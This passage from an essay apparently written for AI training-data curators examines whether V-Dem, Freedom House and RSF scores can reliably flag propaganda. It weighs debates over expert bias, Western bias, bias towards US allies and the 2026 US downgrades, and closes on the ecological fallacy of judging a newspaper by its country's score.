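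Freedom House's scores began to decline around the time it changed its method. For its 2006 edition it reworded several questions and increased the number of analysts from 14 to 23, and by the 2023 report it had 128. Weitzel and colleagues think these changes may explain why its scores fell earlier than those of the other indices.

For a filter, disagreement about individual countries matters more than the overall correlation. V-Dem's electoral index and Freedom House's political rights score have a correlation of 0.90. Suppose a team uses each index to exclude the press of countries below the median. If the two sets of scores follow a joint normal distribution, arccos(0.90)/π, or about 14%, of countries would fall on opposite sides of the two medians. Out of 180 countries, about 26 would have their press excluded under one index but kept under the other.

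Freedom House says that Mexico has been an electoral democracy since 2000, while V-Dem now classifies it as an electoral autocracy, though with an uncertainty interval that crosses the threshold between the two categories. The organisations define and weigh the elements of democracy differently, so neither is necessarily mistaken. A curation team would have to choose between their definitions, and neither organisation designed its definition to identify propaganda.

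### Scores from different years

Scores from before and after 2022 are also hard to compare, because RSF replaced its method that year. The old method used different criteria, and a lower score meant a freer press. RSF advised care in comparing the new rankings with the old ones.

People still compare RSF scores from before and after its 2022 change in method. The University of Padova Human Rights Centre's *Reporters without borders* reports that less than 1% of the world's population now lives in a country where RSF rates press freedom as "good", compared with 20% in 2002. Much of that fall may be real, but nobody can tell from the two figures how much of it is due to the change in method. A team filtering web snapshots going back to 2013 would need scores from both periods, and a single cut-off would not mean the same thing before and after 2022.

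V-Dem's coders can revise their ratings of past years, which helps keep the series consistent but lets later events influence those ratings. Weidmann (2024), in *Recent Events and the Coding of Cross-National Indicators*, tested for this using the dates on which coders entered their ratings. Dramatic events shortly before the coding had a small but visible effect on the ratings of earlier years, mainly for questions directly related to the event. If police in Kestria raided the *Courier* this spring, a coder might rate Kestria's press freedom in 2015 slightly lower.

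*Hindsight bias in expert surveys* examines a similar effect in V-Dem's data. Coders disagreed significantly more about the years leading up to a democratic crisis, possibly because some of them judged those years in light of the crisis that followed. Disagreement alone doesn't show which coders were right, and Weidmann considers the effect of recent events too small to make the data unreliable. The effect would matter only for a country close to the cut-off.

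### The charge that experts have become too pessimistic

A bias that affected all the experts at once would be more serious. In early 2023 the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng circulated a paper suggesting that such a bias might explain part of the decline in democracy, or "backsliding", that V-Dem and Freedom House report. The paper led to a special issue of *PS: Political Science & Politics*, which ends with Little and Meng's *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024).

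Little and Meng wanted indicators that require little judgement, so that any qualified person with the same information would give the same answer. They collected 15 and averaged 12 of them, with equal weights, into an "objective index". The index includes the share of adults who can vote, the winners' share of votes and seats, how long the ruling party has held power, whether several parties can compete and whether the constitution limits a leader's time in office.

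They reasoned that if democracy were in serious decline worldwide, rulers should be winning elections more often or staying in power longer. But ruling parties have lost elections at roughly the same rate since the early 2000s, and the objective index is mostly flat. The figures for the press were mixed. Up to 2021, the number of journalists in jail had been rising for about two decades, while the number murdered had been falling since about 2008.

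Little and Meng offered two explanations for the difference between their index and the experts' scores. Rulers may now use subtler methods, such as weakening the courts, which experts notice but simple counts don't capture. Experts may also have become stricter or more pessimistic, perhaps because they read so much about the decline of democracy. Little and Meng thought both could be true, but that expert bias "likely explains at least some of the discrepancy".

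Their argument about bias comes down to simple addition:

change in the average score = change in democracy + change in the experts' shared bias

If the true average stays at 0.52 but every expert starts scoring 0.02 more harshly, the published average falls to 0.50. V-Dem's statistical model can't correct for this, because it treats each expert's standards as fixed over time.

### V-Dem's reply

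Knutsen and colleagues, who include leaders of the V-Dem project, accept that their model would probably miss a shift that all of a country's coders made together, but they doubt this has happened. V-Dem's coders answer specific questions, such as how much violence there was at an election, and general gloom about democracy should affect those answers less than it would affect a single overall rating. Since 2020 V-Dem has also asked new coders to rate selected dates back to 1900, so that they judge recent years against a longer history.

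They also looked for signs of bias in the data. Between 2012 and 2022, 32 countries had a clear decline on the Electoral Democracy Index and 11 had a clear improvement, while more than 100 had no statistically significant change. If coders had all become more pessimistic, the decline should have been more widespread. The decline also varied by subject, with scores for censorship, freedom of expression and the repression of civil society falling most often and scores for the conduct of elections least often.

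This is good evidence against a bias that lowers every score by the same amount, but weaker evidence against one that affects only some countries or questions. News coverage of backsliding concentrates on a few countries, and the questions whose scores fell most are also among the hardest to check against public records. Those questions include the ones about the press, which a developer would need for a propaganda label.

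Coders can revise their earlier ratings, and another test checked whether they had. If coders had become more pessimistic, some should have found their old scores too generous and changed them. Across the 23 questions that feed into the electoral index, less than 1.4% of experts had changed their scores, and the changes did not lean pessimistic. But a coder can judge 2022 more harshly than before without going back to correct 2012, so the test could easily miss the kind of bias Little and Meng had in mind.

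Knutsen and colleagues' criticism of the objective index is more convincing. The index gives China a perfect 1.00 for every year from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre, when V-Dem's score was 0.10. China got this score because the index had data on only four indicators for it, all easy to satisfy, and because its constitution limited leaders' terms. When China removed the limit in 2018, its score fell to 0.75. Turkey got its highest score, 0.95, in 1980, the year of a military coup.

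The missing data also affect the global trend. At least a quarter of the indicators are missing for 43% of country-years. Gaps are more common in less democratic countries and in countries where V-Dem finds a decline, so the index is likely to understate backsliding. Even the facts behind the index require some judgement. In one of its main sources, a dataset on elections, two coders agreed on average in 83% of the cases they had both checked.

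In their closing article, Little and Meng reply that they never intended the index to score individual countries and had warned against using it that way. For example, it puts Afghanistan above Canada, partly because of missing data. They use it only to follow global trends, which implies that it is valid for that purpose. They add that none of their critics disputes the finding about elections, and ask why rulers who have weakened people's rights are not staying in power longer.

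Little and Meng suggested that many experts live in the United States and hear the same alarming news. Gorokhovskaia (2024), a research director at Freedom House, disputes this on its behalf in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* by pointing to who its analysts are.

### A prediction from observable facts

Weitzel and colleagues tried to avoid both the experts' possible bias and the weaknesses of the objective index. They trained a random forest, a statistical method that combines many decision trees, to predict each democracy index from 26 observable facts about elections and voting. They trained it only on data from before 2000, when few people were talking about backsliding, and then used it to predict scores for later years. If experts had become harsher since 2000, their scores should fall below the predictions.

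V-Dem's average for 2022 was 0.494, and the model predicted 0.542. V-Dem's average starts to decline in 2013, and the predicted average in 2018. Freedom House's average was 0.526 and the model predicted 0.641, a gap more than twice as large. Weitzel and colleagues conclude that democracy has at most declined modestly.

The gap between a score and the model's prediction doesn't put a firm limit on the bias, because the model relies on election results being as good a guide to democracy now as they were in the twentieth century. If rulers have learned to hold respectable elections while pressuring judges and editors, the experts may be right and the predictions too optimistic.

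### Tests on the experts themselves

*Expert Bias and Democratic Erosion* (Bergeron-Boutin, Carey and colleagues, 2024) studies the experts directly, using surveys of American political scientists by Bright Line Watch, a group that monitors threats to democracy in the United States. Most of the researchers belong to the group, and they admit that they may be part of the problem if experts are too alarmed.

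Frequent participants in such surveys were not more pessimistic than occasional ones, which is evidence that alarmed experts were not more likely to take part. Social media use made little difference either. In October 2022, experts who did not use Twitter gave American democracy an average of 65 out of 100. Twitter users who did not regularly post about American democracy gave an average of 68, and those who posted about it at least weekly gave 66.

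In a mid-2023 survey of 544 experts, 44 said they had worked for V-Dem and another 16 said they had declined an invitation. Each expert also rated the United States and six countries drawn at random from a list of 12. On average, experts whom V-Dem had invited rated 12 of the 13 countries higher than the other experts did, and those willing to work for V-Dem rated all 13 higher than those who were unwilling. Most of these differences were not statistically significant, but their direction is the opposite of what we would expect if V-Dem attracted pessimists.

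Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues acknowledge that their study could not test whether the whole profession had become too pessimistic. Comparing V-Dem's coders with other political scientists would not reveal a bias they all share. The general public is a more independent comparison, and experts consistently rated American democracy about 10 points higher than the public did. That makes experts look less alarmist, though the public could be too pessimistic as well.

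Marquardt, Pemstein and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing the charge in *Global Trends and Expert Perceptions*. They added a short survey to V-Dem's 2024 coding round, and 334 coders, about 20% of those eligible, completed it. Of these, 88% thought democracy had declined worldwide over the past decade, and 68% expected it to decline over the next. Coders who were more pessimistic about the world were also more pessimistic about their own country.

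That correlation could arise in either direction. Pessimism about the world might make a coder view Kestria more negatively, or watching Kestria's government arrest reporters might make a coder more pessimistic about the world. To separate the two, Marquardt and colleagues randomly chose about half of the coders to answer the question about global democracy first. If thinking about the world makes people more pessimistic about their own country, this group should have given more negative answers about it. The survey also asked about trends in the country's restaurants, which should have nothing to do with democracy. In the table, 0 means a substantial decline over the past decade, 0.5 no change and 1 a substantial improvement.

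| Subject | Own country first | World first | Difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy | 0.35 | 0.31 | −0.04 (−0.11 to 0.02) |
| Restaurants | 0.71 | 0.63 | −0.08 (−0.14 to −0.02) |

The question about the world made coders significantly gloomier about restaurants but not about democracy. Marquardt and colleagues take this as evidence that experts can keep their general mood from affecting their judgments about their own subject. They may be right, but the interval for democracy includes −0.08, the effect on restaurants, so the experiment can't rule out an equally large effect on democracy. The experiment is also a weak test of what Little and Meng proposed, because one extra question will hardly change the mood of people who have been reading about the decline of democracy for years.

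The coders' actual ratings are better evidence. Marquardt and colleagues compared the survey answers with how each coder's ratings of their main country had changed between 2012 and 2023. On the questions behind V-Dem's Liberal Democracy Index, these changes were more strongly related to a coder's view of their own country (a coefficient of 0.16) than to their view of the world (0.09). In a simulation, replacing the mostly pessimistic coders with equally optimistic ones moved the typical change in a rating from −0.03 to 0.04, where −1 is a fall from the top of the scale to the bottom. These are correlations, so pessimism may not have caused even this small difference.

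Together, the tests make it unlikely that pessimism has produced most of the reported decline. But they don't rule out a small bias, and V-Dem's own researchers ran several of them. Little and Meng welcomed the earlier tests but noted that none directly examined a bias that grows over time. The 2025 survey took place in a single year, so it doesn't settle whether bias has grown either.

### What objectivity can mean

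Crasnow, a philosopher of science, argues that both sides use too narrow an idea of objectivity. People can call an expert objective for being detached, a method for being reliable, or a result for getting something right about the world. Little and Meng start with whether the experts are detached, and V-Dem responds mainly by pointing to its methods. Neither detached experts nor reliable methods can settle whether the scores get democracy right, because people disagree about what democracy is.

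She compares the problem to the history of the thermometer. Early scientists had no correct thermometer to check their instruments against. They started from the feeling of heat, built rough devices, used them to learn more about temperature and then improved the devices. Political scientists can likewise start from theories of democracy, build measures, use them in research and revise the theories and measures when the results don't fit. For example, if a new index implied that democracies often fight wars with each other, its makers would have to explain why so much earlier research found the opposite.

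On Crasnow's account, a measure is objective to the extent that its use fits with theory, evidence and the aims of research. One objection is that researchers could share a bias that fits with everything else they believe. Crasnow doesn't claim that her account proves V-Dem right. She notes that disputes about measuring democracy are partly disputes about values, and that autocratic rulers have cited Little and Meng's work as evidence that claims of democratic backsliding are exaggerated.

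On her account, a curation team would have to begin testing V-Dem's scores as a measure of propaganda. Political scientists have used and corrected the scores for years, checking them against elections, wars and the histories of particular countries, but nobody has put them through a comparable process for propaganda. A team could start by reading a sample of articles from high-scoring and low-scoring countries and checking how many a state had directed.

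### Choosing a cut-off

Little and Meng mainly question whether the global average has fallen by a few hundredths of a point. They do not claim that V-Dem has misjudged any particular country, and they agree that democracy has declined in some. A shift of a few hundredths is central to research on the global trend, but it affects a curation team's decisions only for countries near the cut-off.

Expert bias could matter a good deal for countries near a cut-off. If bias explained the whole gap between V-Dem's 2022 average and the prediction by Weitzel and colleagues, and were the same everywhere, a country that deserved 0.54 would get about 0.49. A team using a cut-off of 0.5 would then exclude that country's newspapers because the experts' standards had changed. But the gap varies between countries. V-Dem's assessment of the period since 2000 is noticeably more negative than the model's for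 ten countries, including India, Hungary, the Philippines and Turkey. The experts may have been too harsh on these countries, or they may have noticed abuses that election data don't show.

A team could guard against a uniform bias by excluding countries by rank, such as the lowest-scoring third, because the order stays the same if every score falls by the same amount. But this rule would always exclude a third of countries, even if every country became freer, and it would not help if experts had become harsher about some countries than others.

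Replacing the experts with the objective index would be worse. A filter based on that index would have kept the Chinese state press of 1989 in the training data at any cut-off, even the maximum of 1.00. The index's coding rules involve less judgement than V-Dem's, but it measures something even further from propaganda.

The dispute makes almost no difference for countries at the extremes. When Bright Line Watch asked about 14 countries in 2022, experts and the American public put them in nearly the same order, with Canada at the top and North Korea at the bottom. The experts gave North Korea an average of 2 out of 100, a score too low to be plausibly explained by pessimism. But a curation team can distrust North Korean newspapers without an index. It is more likely to need one for countries in the middle, where a small bias or a different choice of index can change the result.

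## The charge of Western bias and the tests of it

Governments with low scores often reply that the indices are Western. This can mean that the indices measure a liberal, Western idea of democracy, that Western governments pay for them, that the coders come from the West or studied there, or that countries friendly to the West score higher than they deserve. People often treat these as a single charge, although each needs its own kind of evidence.

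| Charge | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The concept is Western | Countries' ranks change a lot under another definition of democracy |
| Western governments pay for the scores | Scores follow the funder's interests, or change when the money stops |
| The coders are Western | Coders from different places rate the same country differently |
| Western allies get better scores | Allies score higher than other measures of democracy would predict |

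The charges also have different consequences for a filter. If coders favour allies, some scores are wrong and a curation team will exclude the wrong newspapers. If the concept is Western, the scores may accurately measure something that part of the world does not accept as the standard.

### India's objections

In 2021 Freedom House lowered India from Free to Partly Free, and V-Dem reclassified it as an electoral autocracy. According to openDemocracy, India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, said such organisations "invent their rules, their parameters, pass their judgements".

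The next year, Sanjeev Sanyal, a member of the prime minister's Economic Advisory Council, and Aakanksha Arora, the council's deputy director, wrote a more detailed reply, which the council published without endorsing. *Why India Does Poorly on Global Perception Indices* (Sanyal and Arora, 2022) examines Freedom House, V-Dem and the Democracy Index of the Economist Intelligence Unit (EIU), a British research company. Sanyal and Arora are concerned about money as well as reputation, because the World Bank uses all three in its governance indicators. They say these indicators account for 18% to 20% of a sovereign rating, the assessment of how likely a government is to repay its debts.

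Their main evidence is that India's scores in V-Dem's data stayed high on measures based on facts anyone can look up, but fell on measures based mainly on experts' opinions.

| V-Dem measure for India | 2013 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of population with the vote | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Elected officials | 0.996 | 0.996 |
| Clean elections | 0.785 | 0.552 |
| Freedom of association | 0.863 | 0.720 |
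| Freedom of expression | 0.882 | 0.598 |
| Liberal Democracy Index | 0.567 | 0.357 |

The contrast is real but doesn't show that the experts are wrong. During the Emergency of the 1970s, India's government censored the press and jailed its opponents without taking away citizens' legal right to vote. A measure of who may vote would have missed what Sanyal and Arora themselves call a period of "obvious political repression".

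They also object that Freedom House put India in the same category in 2022 as during the Emergency and the economic reforms of 1991–96, and that V-Dem treats today's India like India during the Emergency. But two periods in the same category aren't necessarily alike, because a country can get the same total score for different faults.

Some of Sanyal and Arora's comparisons are weak. They find it strange that Freedom House scores Timor-Leste and Montenegro, which became independent only in the 2000s, higher than India, but the scores describe present conditions, and a young state can hold fair elections. They have a better case when they ask Freedom House to explain India's score. Freedom House noted that village councils in India may discriminate against women and minorities, but did not explain whether this had become worse while India's score was falling. It also cited the killing of five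 Indian journalists in 2021, the most in any country. Sanyal and Arora reply that this was 11% of the world total, while India has 22% of the world's population excluding China, which the data on killings did not cover.

The EIU normally takes some answers from opinion polls, mainly the World Values Survey. The latest survey available for India dated from 2012, so Sanyal and Arora conclude that experts had answered every question since then. They also point out that experts can each apply a different standard to generic questions such as "How pervasive is corruption?"

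Most of the paper's criticism is that the scoring is arbitrary and secretive, which could harm any country. One of its examples is evidence against a pro-American bias, since V-Dem's measure of how much a country uses referendums gives zero to both India and the United States, but 0.151 to Cuba and 0.064 to Belarus. The paper recommends that India ask the World Bank to demand more transparency from the indices' publishers, and that Indian think tanks build rival indices, which would at least allow comparison.

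### A liberal idea of democracy

China's government rejects the standard itself. In a 2021 white paper, it argued that a country's own people, not a few outsiders, should judge whether it is democratic. It also argued that China has a "whole-process people's democracy" in which consultation and results matter more than competition between parties. Correcting coders' errors could not answer this objection, because Chinese officials and V-Dem would still disagree about what to measure.

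The Italian political scientist Diego Giannone made an academic version of the charge against Freedom House in a 2010 article. He traced changes in its questionnaire since the 1970s and argued that they had moved its idea of democracy towards neoliberalism, giving more weight to private property and economic freedom and less to social equality. Published ratings can also spread the definition of democracy they are based on. *Should we trust democracy ratings* argues that for some audiences the ratings define democracy as well as measure it.

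V-Dem doesn't hide its choice. It calls its main score the Liberal Democracy Index and publishes separate measures for egalitarian, participatory and deliberative ideas of democracy. This makes part of the charge testable. If a liberal definition were holding India down, India should rank higher on the other measures. Sanyal and Arora list its ranks in V-Dem's 2022 report:

| V-Dem measure | India's rank |
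|---|---|
| Liberal component (courts, legislature, individual rights) | 69 |
| Participatory component | 85 |
| Liberal Democracy Index | 93 |
| Electoral Democracy Index | 100 |
| Deliberative component | 102 |
| Egalitarian component | 114 |

India ranked highest on the most distinctively liberal part and lowest on the egalitarian part. Replacing the liberal definition with one of V-Dem's alternatives would therefore do little to improve India's rank, and the egalitarian definition would lower it. However, all of these measures rely on the same experts' judgements, so the comparison tests for bias only in the definition.

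Ideas of democracy differ somewhat between places, even among V-Dem's coders. *National Identity and Democracy Ratings* (Bush and Platas 2024) compares coders who are citizens of the country they rate with coders who are not. Citizens agreed more strongly than non-citizens that majority rule, consensus and participation are essential to democracy, but in African countries they agreed less strongly with the electoral principle.

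The concept behind the indices is liberal, as critics charge, but a user who accepts the concept has no reason to treat this as an error. It matters for a propaganda label because the label assumes a view of what the press is for. China's Communist Party openly expects the media to serve the Party. A curation team that treats state direction as a fault has already rejected that view, whether or not it uses an index.

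### Who pays

Russian officials have long described Western monitoring groups as tools of foreign policy. Russia declared Freedom House an "undesirable organisation" in 2024 and RSF in 2025, which makes it illegal for Russians to take part in their work. Such bans push the publishers towards using exiles and foreigners as coders, which makes the charge about coders more accurate.

The charge that Western funding biases the indices is easiest to make against Freedom House. For years most of its income came from US government grants, largely for programmes that support activists abroad. In early 2025 the Trump administration froze American foreign aid and then cancelled much of it, and Freedom House lost many of those grants. RSF, based in Paris, relies on public grants, many of them European, and on foundations, donations and sales of its photography books, so it was less exposed to the cuts.

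V-Dem's funding is mostly public and largely Swedish. Coppedge, Gerring and colleagues (2026), in *Organization and Management*, list the Swedish Research Council as a current funder and say the University of Gothenburg has given substantial support in every phase. Sweden's foreign ministry helped pay for the pilot study in 2011, and the University of Notre Dame in the United States contributed in the early years.

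Western governments pay for much of this work. The best evidence on whether they influence the scores is how Freedom House has rated the United States, its largest funder. Freedom House lowered the US score from 94 points for 2010 to 83 for 2020, a period in which the US government provided most of its income. This suggests that the funding did not buy good scores. Most of the decline came before the aid cuts, though the further drop to 81 in the first report after them could be read as retaliation.

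Funding could still influence an index even if the funder never interferes with a score. A government that funds democracy programmes will probably choose organisations that already share its idea of democracy. That influence would show up in how the index defines democracy, so the American downgrades are not evidence against it.

### Where the coders come from

According to Coppedge and colleagues, about two-thirds of V-Dem's experts are nationals or residents of the country they rate. The simplest version of the charge, that foreigners do the rating, is therefore mostly false of V-Dem. Sanyal and Arora complain, with more justification, that Freedom House's report doesn't make its analysts' nationalities clear.

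A coder's nationality is only a rough guide to their outlook. V-Dem counts an Indian political scientist with a doctorate from Chicago as a national of India. Because its coders are anonymous, outsiders can't test whether a Western education affects the scores.

Researchers first looked for bias in individual judges at a time when one person might rate the whole world. Raymond Gastil, for example, created Freedom House's survey and ran it until the end of the 1980s. In *Subjective Measures of Liberal Democracy*, Bollen and Paxton (2000) studied widely used ratings from 1972 to 1988. Their method compares judges who each rate several things. If one judge rates a country unusually high on both party competition and civil liberties, and other judges who rate the same things do not, the excess in both ratings probably comes from the judge. They found such errors, which were related to traits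 of the countries and so would not cancel out in a comparison between types of country.

They considered three sources of error: the information a judge has, how the judge interprets it, and how the judge turns that interpretation into a number. V-Dem uses several coders and estimates each one's thresholds, which addresses the third source better than the other two.

Bush and Platas ran a more direct test in Uganda, where President Yoweri Museveni has governed for nearly 40 years while holding elections that the opposition can contest but has never won. In 2019 they invited 220 specialists on Ugandan politics, from Uganda, North America and Europe, to answer Freedom House's 25 questions about the country. 118 specialists answered at least some of the questions, and Bush and Platas excluded 31 who could not name the speaker of Uganda's parliament. On a 100-point scale, the Ugandan experts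 rated the country about 10.5 points higher than the others did. The Ugandans' average was comfortably within Partly Free, while the others' average was on the border between Partly Free and Not Free.

The gap between local experts and outsiders may be larger in the survey than in a real rating, because Freedom House discusses scores at a meeting and the survey had no such meeting. The gap also doesn't show which group was right, and Bush and Platas take no side. Local experts followed more Ugandan news sources and did better on questions about the country's politics, but outsiders may find it easier to compare Uganda with other countries.

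One result complicates the idea that local experts simply have lower standards. Bush and Platas asked outsiders and Ugandans to rate the freedom of an imaginary man who plans to vote for an opposition party that is campaigning freely. On a scale from 0 to 4, outsiders gave an average of 3.3 and Ugandans 2.5. The Ugandans judged this case more strictly but still rated their own country more generously than the outsiders did.

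Bush and Platas then examined overall scores from nearly 2,300 V-Dem coders in 180 countries, each of whom had rated how democratic their main country was in 2012 on a scale from 0 to 100. Nationals gave scores 6.9 points higher than foreigners did, but foreigners may have rated less democratic countries. A fairer test compares nationals and foreigners who rated the same country. In that comparison, nationality made almost no difference on average (−0.5 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.7 to 1.7).

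Differences in opposite directions can average out to near zero. In rich countries, nationals gave higher scores than foreigners did, while in poor countries foreigners gave slightly higher scores. This is nearly the opposite of what the charge of Western bias predicts, since foreign coders were not harsher on most poor or African countries. If anything, Western coders may rate their own countries too generously.

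Differences between nationals and foreigners were common on individual questions. Bush and Platas tested 71 questions, comparing coders for the same country and year. The table shows the number of questions on which the two groups' answers differed significantly.

| Subject | Nationals more favourable | Nationals less favourable | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elections | 11 | 0 | 1 |
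| Civil liberty | 12 | 5 | 2 |
| Media | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All 71 questions | 43 | 14 | 14 |

The media questions are the most relevant to a filter, and they show the least sign of a national divide among coders. The counts show the direction of each difference but not its size, and in a dataset this large even a small difference can be statistically significant. The counts also seem to conflict with V-Dem's finding that coders judge their own countries more harshly than outsiders do. The two results may cover different coders and questions, but together they cast doubt on any simple rule about foreign coders.

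Even if foreigners and nationals agree, coders on different continents might use the scale differently. V-Dem's vignettes make it possible to check this, because everyone rates the same imaginary country. *A Pilot Study using Anchoring Vignettes and the Rasch Probabilistic Model* (Vieira 2024), a master's dissertation at a university in Rio de Janeiro, examined 142 coders' answers to seven questions about public debate and social policy. For each question, Vieira used the vignettes written to represent the worst and best cases. Vieira counted an answer as correct if it fell in one of the two lowest categories for the worst case, or one of the two highest for the best case.

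Most coders usually recognised the intended level. The hardest vignette described a society where ordinary people have no part in policy debates, and about half the coders rated it too generously. Accuracy on it differed between continents, which the dissertation identifies only by letter. If a typical coder had a 50% chance of answering correctly, the reported differences imply a chance of about 68% for a similar coder from continent A and 29% for one from continent D.

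That gap is large, but it concerns one vignette. The 14 vignettes and three continents allowed 42 comparisons, of which about two would look significant at the 5% level by chance. None of the questions was about the press. V-Dem also uses vignettes to estimate and correct this kind of difference, although the correction works better when coders on one continent are strict about everything than when they misread a particular text.

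The evidence supports a limited version of the charge. Coders' backgrounds affect some of their answers, in directions that vary by country and question. But V-Dem's data show no general tendency for foreign coders to give lower scores to countries outside the West. Nobody can run the same test on RSF's published scores.

### Whether allies get better scores

Coders with no general view about foreigners might still rate their government's allies too generously. Bush and Platas cite earlier studies in which experts rated their own countries' allies as more democratic than they deserved.

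Nils Steiner, a political scientist at the University of Mainz, tested whether Freedom House favors America's allies in an article for the *Journal of Comparative Policy Analysis*. Those allies are often democracies, so they should score well even without bias. Steiner therefore used other democracy indices to predict each country's Freedom House score and examined how the actual scores differed from the predictions.

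Suppose the other indices imply a score of 50 for a country and Freedom House gives it 56. A single difference of 6 points could be chance or a reasonable disagreement. But if Freedom House's scores are mostly higher than the other indices imply for countries close to the United States, and mostly lower for its opponents, Freedom House is probably favouring America's friends. Steiner compared these differences with several measures of closeness to the United States, including how similar a country's military alliances were to America's.

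Steiner found strong and consistent evidence of a substantial bias towards US allies in Freedom House scores for the years up to 1988. The estimates from 1989 onwards were less consistent but still gave some indication of bias. A working-paper version, *Testing for a Political Bias in Freedom House Democracy Scores* (2011), calls the later bias "smaller, but still existent".

Either of two changes in 1989 could have reduced the bias. The Cold War ended, and Freedom House's own staff took over the survey from Gastil. The later data mostly end in 2000, and Steiner warns against extending the result to recent scores. The alliance measure had also become less reliable by then. It placed Saudi Arabia and Kuwait among the countries least like the United States, although both were US strategic partners.

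Steiner's design can detect only a bias that Freedom House doesn't share with the indices used for comparison, and more data wouldn't remove this limit. If all the indices favoured American allies equally, the comparison would show no bias. Steiner accepts this and leaves open whether the shared idea of democracy is itself biased. Steiner thinks it unlikely, though possible, that Freedom House was right and the other indices were too hard on allies, because the pattern appeared with several indices and several measures of closeness to the United States.

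V-Dem has recently given many American allies low or falling scores. *U.S. Allies Drive Much of World's Democratic Decline, Data Shows*, a news article based on V-Dem's main index, reports that 19 allies became more democratic in the 1990s and six became slightly less so, but that many have declined since the 2010s. V-Dem's latest report puts Saudi Arabia among the lowest-scoring countries in the world and lists Italy and the United Kingdom among those newly moving towards autocracy. These cases don't replace a statistical test for bias, because neutral coders might have given allies even lower scores.

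The charge that Freedom House favours allies is therefore well supported for the Cold War, weakly supported for the 1990s, and unproven for the scores a developer would use today. Steiner's strongest result covers the Cold War, so it matters less for a team filtering recent web pages than for one filtering digitised newspapers from the 1970s.

### The American downgrades of 2026

In March 2026 V-Dem removed the United States from its list of liberal democracies, where it had been for more than 50 years. Nord and colleagues report that the country's score on the Liberal Democracy Index fell by 24% in 2025, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st of 179 countries. The score was 0.79 in 2023 and 0.57 in 2025, about the same as in 1965. V-Dem still classifies the country as an electoral democracy.

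| V-Dem measure for the United States | Before the decline | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits set by Congress on the president | 0.86 | 0.61 |
| Limits set by the courts | 0.90 | 0.84 |
| Civil rights and equality before the law | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| Freedom of expression | 0.94 | 0.73 |

The largest fall was in Congress's power to check the president. Nord and colleagues note that Donald Trump signed 225 executive orders in 2025, while Congress passed 49 laws, almost all on minor matters. They also describe the president's lawsuits against newspapers, White House control over which reporters may cover him, and the dismissal of independent inspectors at 17 or more government agencies. Election scores hardly moved because coders reassess them only in election years, so they were still based on the 2024 vote. The November 2026 midterm elections will therefore affect the next report.

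RSF's index followed in the spring and put the United States 64th of 180, down seven places, between Botswana and Panama. CBS News' *Press freedom worldwide is at lowest level in 25 years* (2026) gives RSF's reasons: what RSF calls Trump's systematic attacks on the press, the detention and expulsion of the Salvadoran journalist Mario Guevara, and cuts to American international broadcasting. RSF had already moved the country from "fairly good" to "problematic" in 2024, before Trump returned to office.

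These downgrades can be read as evidence against a pro-Western tilt, since an index designed to flatter the United States probably wouldn't rank it below 50 other countries. V-Dem also seems to have applied similar standards to India and the United States. In the data that Sanyal and Arora used, India's main score fell by 0.21 between 2013 and 2021. America's fell by 0.22 in two years, to about where India had stood in 2013. The two series are only roughly comparable, because V-Dem revises its past scores each year. Verfassungsblog's *Losing Liberal Democracy* (2026) quotes an interview in which Staffan Lindberg, V-Dem's founding director, said that Trump had done in one year what took Narendra Modi in India and Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey about ten.

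The downgrades of the United States are strong evidence against the idea that Washington controls the scores, and weaker evidence against favouritism towards allies. They are not evidence against the charge that the standard itself is Western. The coders lowered the US scores because they judged that the country had departed from a liberal standard, and a Chinese official could accept every one of those judgements while still rejecting the standard.

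American conservatives have long made a different accusation, that the indices favor the left, and the downgrades may seem to confirm it. *Freedom House Turns Partisan*, published by two conservative think tanks, the Heritage Foundation and the Hudson Institute, examines how Freedom House's 2018 report treats the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel, Denmark and Poland, and finds a consistent bias against mainstream conservative parties. It argues that Freedom House treats disputed policies on immigration, policing, abortion and marriage as questions of human rights, and so puts one side's position beyond democratic debate. A reader who accepts this could see the 2025 downgrades as left-leaning academics' judgment of a president they dislike.

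Recent recoveries partly fit this reading. Brazil and Poland both began to improve in V-Dem's data around the time voters replaced right-wing governments. GIJN also notes that Argentina and El Salvador, whose presidents are Trump's allies, fell in RSF's ranking this year or have fallen far since those presidents took power. But V-Dem also records a decline in Mexico under a left-wing government, and reports that left-wing Nicaragua has lost more freedom of expression than any other country now becoming more autocratic.

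The American scores leave room for political judgement. Anyone can count executive orders and lawsuits, but an expert has to decide whether a Congress controlled by the president's party has given up its duty or simply agrees with him. V-Dem's coders lowered congressional oversight from 3.2 to 1.4 on a scale from 0 to 4, and an expert who supported Trump's programme might have lowered it much less. Nord and colleagues do not help their case with conservatives by accusing the administration of "contempt for the judiciary" in one of their headings. But the institute's staff wrote that heading, and the coders had submitted their ratings separately.

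Existing tests don't settle whether the coders are partisan. Bergeron-Boutin and colleagues compared V-Dem's coders with other political scientists, which can't show whether the whole profession leans left. In the Uganda survey, Bush and Platas asked experts to place themselves on a left-right scale and found that nationality affected the ratings more than ideology did. But few of those experts had a personal stake in Ugandan party politics, whereas an American coder rating the United States in 2025 had probably voted for or against the president. A fair test would compare how conservative and liberal experts rated the same American institutions in the same year, and repeat the comparison under presidents of both parties.

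## From a country's score to a label on a website

Suppose the experts have judged every country correctly, and Kestria, the invented country, deserves its 48 points. A curation team still has to judge the *Kestria Courier*, and filtering by country score assumes that the newspaper resembles its country. Statisticians call this the ecological fallacy, the mistake of treating what is true of a group as true of each member.

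### Groups and their members

Robinson's *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals* (1950) is the classic demonstration that a correlation across groups can differ from the correlation across individuals. In the 1930 United States census, about 10% of people born abroad were illiterate, compared with 3% of people born in the country, so foreign birth and illiteracy had a small positive correlation of 0.118. But across the 48 states, the correlation between the percentage of immigrants and the percentage of illiterate people was −0.526, because immigrants had mostly settled in states where people born in the country were well educated. Someone who saw only the state figures could have wrongly concluded that immigrants were more likely to be literate than people born in the country.

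The two results can differ this much because a group's totals don't show how traits combine in its members. The state figures give the number of immigrants and the number of illiterate people, but not the number of illiterate immigrants, and many different numbers would fit the same totals.

Comparisons between countries can go wrong in the same way. *Mind the level*, a critique of two psychology papers, cites a correlation of −0.50 between religiosity and life satisfaction across countries. Studies of individuals find the opposite, that religious people tend to be more satisfied with their lives.

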